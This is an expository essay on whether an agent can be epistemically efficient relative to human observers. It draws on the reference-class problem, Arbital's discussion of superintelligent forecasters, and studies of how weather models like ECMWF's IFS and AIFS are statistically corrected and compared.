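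The observer still has to learn about her errors from past cases, and a narrow group may contain very few. Philosophers have discussed a version of this difficulty, called the reference-class problem, since John Venn's work in 1866. Any event belongs to many classes, and its frequency can differ from one class to the next. In an example from Renée Bolinger, 1,000 people attended a rodeo and only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred, who attended, is a Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he paid is 1% if we class him as an attendee, 90% as a scout and 67% as a Canadian.

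Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That doesn't help with Alfred, because he is the only Canadian scout. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies, because they also have to decide which facts about Alfred to rely on.

The problem shrinks when forecasters make many predictions. Suppose that on 400 days one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and another gives 50%, because they group past days differently. However often it rains on those days, at least one forecaster is off by 10 points or more, and the outcomes will show which. Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein proved in 2023 that two forecasters who keep correcting themselves like this will soon nearly agree on almost every case, and that the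 corrections never make their Brier scores worse. The forecasters don't have to decide in advance which classes matter, because they check the ones where they disagree. But this method can't settle which forecast is right in a single case like Alfred's.

### Facts from outside the domain

Suppose an agent uses records of rainfall, planted area and past prices to forecast whether the price of wheat will jump before the harvest. War breaks out between major exporters before one harvest in ten. The price jumps in 55% of years with a war and 5% of years without one, or 10% of years overall. If the farming records look much the same every year, the agent will forecast 10% every year.

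The agent's record will look perfectly calibrated however long it grows, because the price does jump in about one year in ten. But once a war has started, a diplomat who knows nothing about farming can tell that the forecast is 45 points too low. The agent can't discover this from its record, which lists harvests and prices but not wars.

Arbital requires an efficient agent to be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as ours, which this agent can't do. If the truth is sometimes a possibility that people consider and the agent can't, people will sometimes predict better. To become efficient relative to the diplomat, the wheat agent would have to learn about wars or take account of someone who knows about them. With defensive forecasting, for example, it could adjust its price to the diplomat's bets without understanding them. But its forecasts about wheat would then depend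 on knowledge from another domain.

Chess is much closer to a closed domain, because almost everything that determines the best move is on the board. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess program from 1985 with one from 2015. A fairly strong amateur might beat the older program and notice quirks, such as moving its queen more often than winning requires. An ordinary person can't find any such flaw in the newer program without a computer's help. Although this is efficiency in choosing moves, which Arbital calls instrumental efficiency, it shows that an agent can be efficient relative to most people in one domain without any information about the rest of the world.

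Even in chess, whether a program can be efficient in that domain alone depends on the question. If someone asks the program how likely White is to win a particular game, facts from outside the board matter. A spectator who knows that White is a beginner can predict that an estimate based only on the position will be too high.

### Can an agent correct itself into efficiency?

One reader's comment on the Arbital entry argues that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. It assumes that an AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about. It also assumes that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors left in its own forecasts. Suppose, then, that humans could predict one of those errors. The superintelligence could predict it too, and would already have corrected it. So no such error can exist. (The comment's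 last line accidentally states the opposite conclusion, but the intended argument is clear.)

The assumption that an agent will correct its own biases is plausible if the agent cares only about accuracy and has checked its record. But physicians who overestimate the chance of pneumonia may have a reason to keep doing so. Knowing about a bias may also not be enough to remove it. The experts on overconfidence whom Lichtenstein and Fischhoff studied knew which way people usually err, and they overcorrected. And an agent may never have looked for its biases in a domain that didn't matter to it before.

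The other assumption fails for an agent that is superior in only one domain. Suppose the temperature in a valley differs from the seasonal average for two unrelated reasons: the air mass over the region, with a standard deviation of 3°C, and local fog, with a standard deviation of 1°C. An agent that predicts the effect of the air mass perfectly but ignores the fog has a mean squared error of 1. A farmer who knows nothing about air masses but predicts the effect of the fog perfectly has a mean squared error of 9. The agent forecasts the temperature much better, yet the farmer can predict all of its errors.

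So being better at a task doesn't make an agent better at predicting its own mistakes in that task. The argument works only if the agent also has all the observer's relevant information and uses it at least as well. The comment derives this condition from the definition of a superintelligence, but an agent that is superior in one domain would have to meet Arbital's learning requirement separately.

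Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, writes in another comment that he has seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rely on epistemic efficiency. Being efficient relative to humans roughly means being "smarter in every way", he says, while people usually discuss systems that are smarter in some ways. In his view, neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when a system becomes efficient relative to humans.

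Eliezer Yudkowsky concedes in his reply that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. He still considers it a basic idea, partly because an AI that isn't efficient in any domain could not even play superhuman chess. But he writes in his own entry that modern chess programs, though far better than any human player, still make moves that look like mistakes to us and may really be mistakes. This supports Christiano's doubt, since a system can be far more capable than people without being efficient relative to the best of them.

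### How meteorologists correct their models

Weather services have corrected their models against past errors for decades. A traditional model calculates the weather from the laws of physics on a grid of points. If the grid places a valley station 300 metres too high, the model's temperatures there will be about 2°C too low. Meteorologists correct such errors with model output statistics, a method from the early 1970s. They use past data from each station to fit a regression that predicts the observed weather from the model's output. For the valley station, the regression would add about 2°C to the model's temperatures.

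Services also run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which gives a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 15 of 50 runs produce rain, the raw forecast is a 30% chance. The runs are usually too similar, which makes the forecasts overconfident, so meteorologists correct the spread as well as the average. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, did this for wind speed with a method called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). It replaces the ensemble with a normal curve, cut off at zero, where

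centre = a + b²·m and variance = c² + d²·s²

Here m is the average of the runs and s² is their variance. Suppose the runs average 5 metres per second with a variance of 0.5, and the fitted values are a = 0.5, b² = 0.8, c² = 1 and d² = 2. The centre of the forecast falls to 4.5, but its variance rises to 2, so the chance of wind above 6 metres per second rises from about 8% to 14%.

Kocsis and Baran chose the four numbers that minimised the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) over the previous 60 days, separately for each station and each number of days ahead. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for the questions "will the wind be at most z?" over every speed z.

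One study compared two ensembles from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) at 9,246 stations in the autumn of 2025: the physics-based IFS and the AIFS, a machine-learned system that became operational that July. The raw AIFS forecasts scored about 4% worse than the raw IFS forecasts, perhaps partly because the AIFS uses a 30-kilometre grid and the IFS a 9-kilometre one. Both raw ensembles did worse than a forecast made from the station's 50 most recent wind speeds.

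After correction, both ensembles beat that simple forecast up to 11 days ahead. The difference between them shrank so much that, with EMOS, the IFS was significantly better only up to four days ahead and on day 15. Someone with 60 days of records could therefore predict much of the error that put the AIFS at a disadvantage.

### What the corrections leave behind

The corrected wind forecasts still had some bias and were overconfident. Kocsis and Baran also tried quantile regression, which estimates each percentile separately without assuming a normal curve. EMOS had the better overall score for the first week, but quantile regression gave better estimates of the 5th percentile at every range. So someone with the same forecasts and outcomes could have improved on EMOS for light winds.

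Outsiders have also found errors in an agency's corrected forecasts. The Japan Meteorological Agency corrects the forecasts from its regional model with several statistical methods, including neural networks. *Improvements to the post-processing of weather forecasts using machine learning* (2026) reports that models built from decision trees generally had lower errors than the agency's corrected forecasts for rain, temperature and wind at 18 locations.

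A correction can also improve forecasts on average while leaving a large bias in the rare cases. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested temperature forecasts over land for 2022, including forecasts of record heat for the place, month and hour. They compared the IFS with two machine-learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. The last column shows how many records occurred for every 100 that the forecast probabilities implied:

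| Forecast, three days ahead | Improvement in CRPS over raw IFS | Records per 100 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS | – | 148 |
| IFS corrected with EMOS | 14% | 72 |
| WeatherGen | 17% | about 95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 97 |

The raw IFS forecasts predicted a third too few heat records. A statistical correction called EMOS made the forecasts well calibrated over all temperatures, but they then implied 39% too many records. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the normal curve EMOS uses gives too much probability to extreme heat. The correction may also have been out of date, because they fitted it to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Whatever the cause, an observer who knew about this pattern could predict an error in forecasts that look calibrated when all temperatures are treated as one domain.

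Which model scores better also depends on the outcome data. Meteorologists often test forecasts against an analysis, an estimate of the weather everywhere that combines observations with a model. One such dataset contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022 and another contained 622,799, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 beat the raw IFS on records in the first dataset, which has a finer grid. In the second, the IFS had the better Brier score three days ahead. The two machine-learned models again did better, by 7% and 10%, when tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

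These results conflict with earlier work by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that AI models underestimate record heat. Wessel and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison used models that forecast a single number. Training such a model to minimise squared error teaches it to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which is usually less extreme than a record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares the models by their potential to predict extremes, and also finds that AI models do better in most cases.

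The results of other comparisons between machine-learned and physics-based ensembles also depend on what one measures. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that the AIFS's errors several days ahead were typically 5% to 15% lower than the IFS's. ECMWF's advisers thought the AIFS was also better at forecasting wind speed, especially over Europe, whereas Kocsis and Baran found the raw AIFS worse. The stations and periods differed, and neither result shows which model is better everywhere. For forecasts several weeks ahead, *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that the machine-learned system outperformed the IFS before calibration, but was no more than competitive with it after the researchers removed the effect of each model's biases.

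A change outside a learned model can also create errors that people predict. The AIFS starts each forecast from the IFS's analysis, and in May 2026 ECMWF changed how the IFS represents snow on sea ice. The AIFS's older training data did not include the new snow scheme. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe finding the problem beforehand and retraining the AIFS with five months of trial data. The retraining helped, but when they tested each version against its own analysis, the new version's errors in Arctic temperature were still up to 30% larger than the old version's had been before the change.

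### Do human forecasters still add anything?

Human forecasters have often been able to predict a model's errors. According to *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), over two decades the US centre's forecasters improved on two American models by 20% to 40%, and on ECMWF's model by 5% to 15%, when forecasting an inch or more of rain for the next day. They also beat model output statistics on maximum temperatures several days ahead, so they corrected errors that the statistical method had left.

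Automated forecasts have improved since then. The US National Weather Service now produces the National Blend of Models, which corrects each model using its recent errors and gives more weight to those that have done best (NOAA, 2026). Ruth, Myrick and Peroutka (c. 2017) reported in *Developing the National Blend of Models for National Weather Service Operations* that the blend generally outperformed the official, human-edited forecasts. But they tested the blend against the same analysis they had tuned it to match, which gave it an advantage.

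Local staff may still know something that the blend does not use. In 2018, a regional river forecast centre began calculating the blend's temperature biases in its own area and producing a corrected version, according to NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Temperature*. All these comparisons predate the machine-learned ensembles of 2025, so they don't show how much a human forecaster could add to those ensembles.

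### When an observer finds no bias

Failing to find a bias is evidence against it, and the evidence is stronger if the test was more likely to detect the bias. Suppose an agent gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 independent days, and its forecasts are 5 percentage points too high or too low. A standard test at the 5% level will detect this bias only about one time in five. If an observer initially thought such a bias was as likely as no bias, failing to find it should lower her probability of bias from 50% to only about 46%. If she instead tested 1,000 such days and didn't find it, her probability should fall from 50% to about 7%.

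She has also tested only for the patterns she thought of. If she checked the agent's forecasts by season, she has learned little about whether they are biased on foggy mornings.

Within the domain, a more useful test is for her to record her own forecasts too. Suppose that on 400 days the agent forecasts a 60% chance of rain and she forecasts 80%. If it rains on about 60% of those days, her disagreement doesn't help her predict the agent's errors, and she should use its forecast the next time they differ in this way. If it rains on 70% of them, she should forecast 70% the next time. If she repeatedly finds that her disagreements don't help her predict its errors, she has good reason to defer to the agent on questions of this kind, even when she can't follow its reasoning.

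This gives her no reason to defer on other kinds of questions, because the test compared her knowledge with the agent's only on rain. She may know things about wheat prices that the agent doesn't, and its success with rain may have depended on daily feedback that wheat prices don't provide. An agent can even be more reliable about one feature of a storm than another. Haiden and Chevallier report that the AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better than the IFS does, but tends to make them too weak. Someone who trusts its forecast of a cyclone's path should still expect stronger winds than it predicts.
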